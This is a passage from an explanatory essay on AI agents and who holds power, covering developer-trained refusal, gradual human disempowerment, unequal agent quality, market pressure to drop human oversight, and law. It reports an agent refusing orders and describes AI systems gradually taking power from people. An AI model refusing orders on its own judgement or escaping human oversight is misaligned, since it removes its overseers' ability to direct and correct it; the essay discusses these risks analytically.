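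Agents can also refuse orders, as at least one did during the attack on Hugging Face. But copies of one model will tend to refuse the same things, so ten agents don't provide ten independent judgements. Much of the power to refuse therefore passes to the developer, which can train a model to reject certain orders or to accept them. The developer's choice is difficult because an agent that always obeys removes a check on the person directing it, but one that refuses on its own judgement is harder for anyone to control.

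Kulveit and colleagues worry that power will pass entirely from people to AI systems, because the work will be too fast and complex for even those directing the agents to follow. This concerns them at least as much as a small group ending up in charge, which they don't think is inevitable.

### Cheap agents, competition and law

The most hopeful reply is that cheap agents give ordinary people abilities that only organisations used to have. The founder runs a shop while keeping her day job, which would once have taken staff and much more money. AI may also help beginners most. In the Norwegian trial, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with its help. If millions of people can start a business, contest a bill or investigate a council's spending, power could become less concentrated.

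This depends on what sort of agents people can afford. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which agents negotiated with one another and consumers with weaker models got systematically worse deals. People in their survey would typically pay $5 a month to automate a task, and would pay nothing in about 30% of cases. If the best agents cost much more, a customer's cheap agent may have to negotiate a refund with a better one. Being able to attempt more also doesn't make someone needed. If everyone can open a lamp shop, the founder will have to compete with more shops for the same number of customers.

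Competition between the companies that supply agents can limit those companies' power. If several offer good agents, the founder can leave a company that treats her badly, provided she can take her records with her. But competition between shops puts pressure on her to give up control. If her rivals let their agents set prices without asking anyone, she may have to do the same to keep up. Rules that apply to every shop could relieve that pressure, because none would lose business by keeping a person in charge.

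Laws can also require human oversight, give customers a right to appeal to a person, or share out the profits from AI. Such laws protect people as long as governments are willing to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will stay willing once they need their citizens less, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Timing matters because people can pass such laws more easily while governments still need their work and taxes.

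*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled before AI could do most jobs, institutions would still need people. Labour's share of American output has stayed around 60% for more than a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could also take over the new jobs that automation has usually created. A large and lasting fall in labour's share would be evidence for their view, and people would then need some other source of income and influence.
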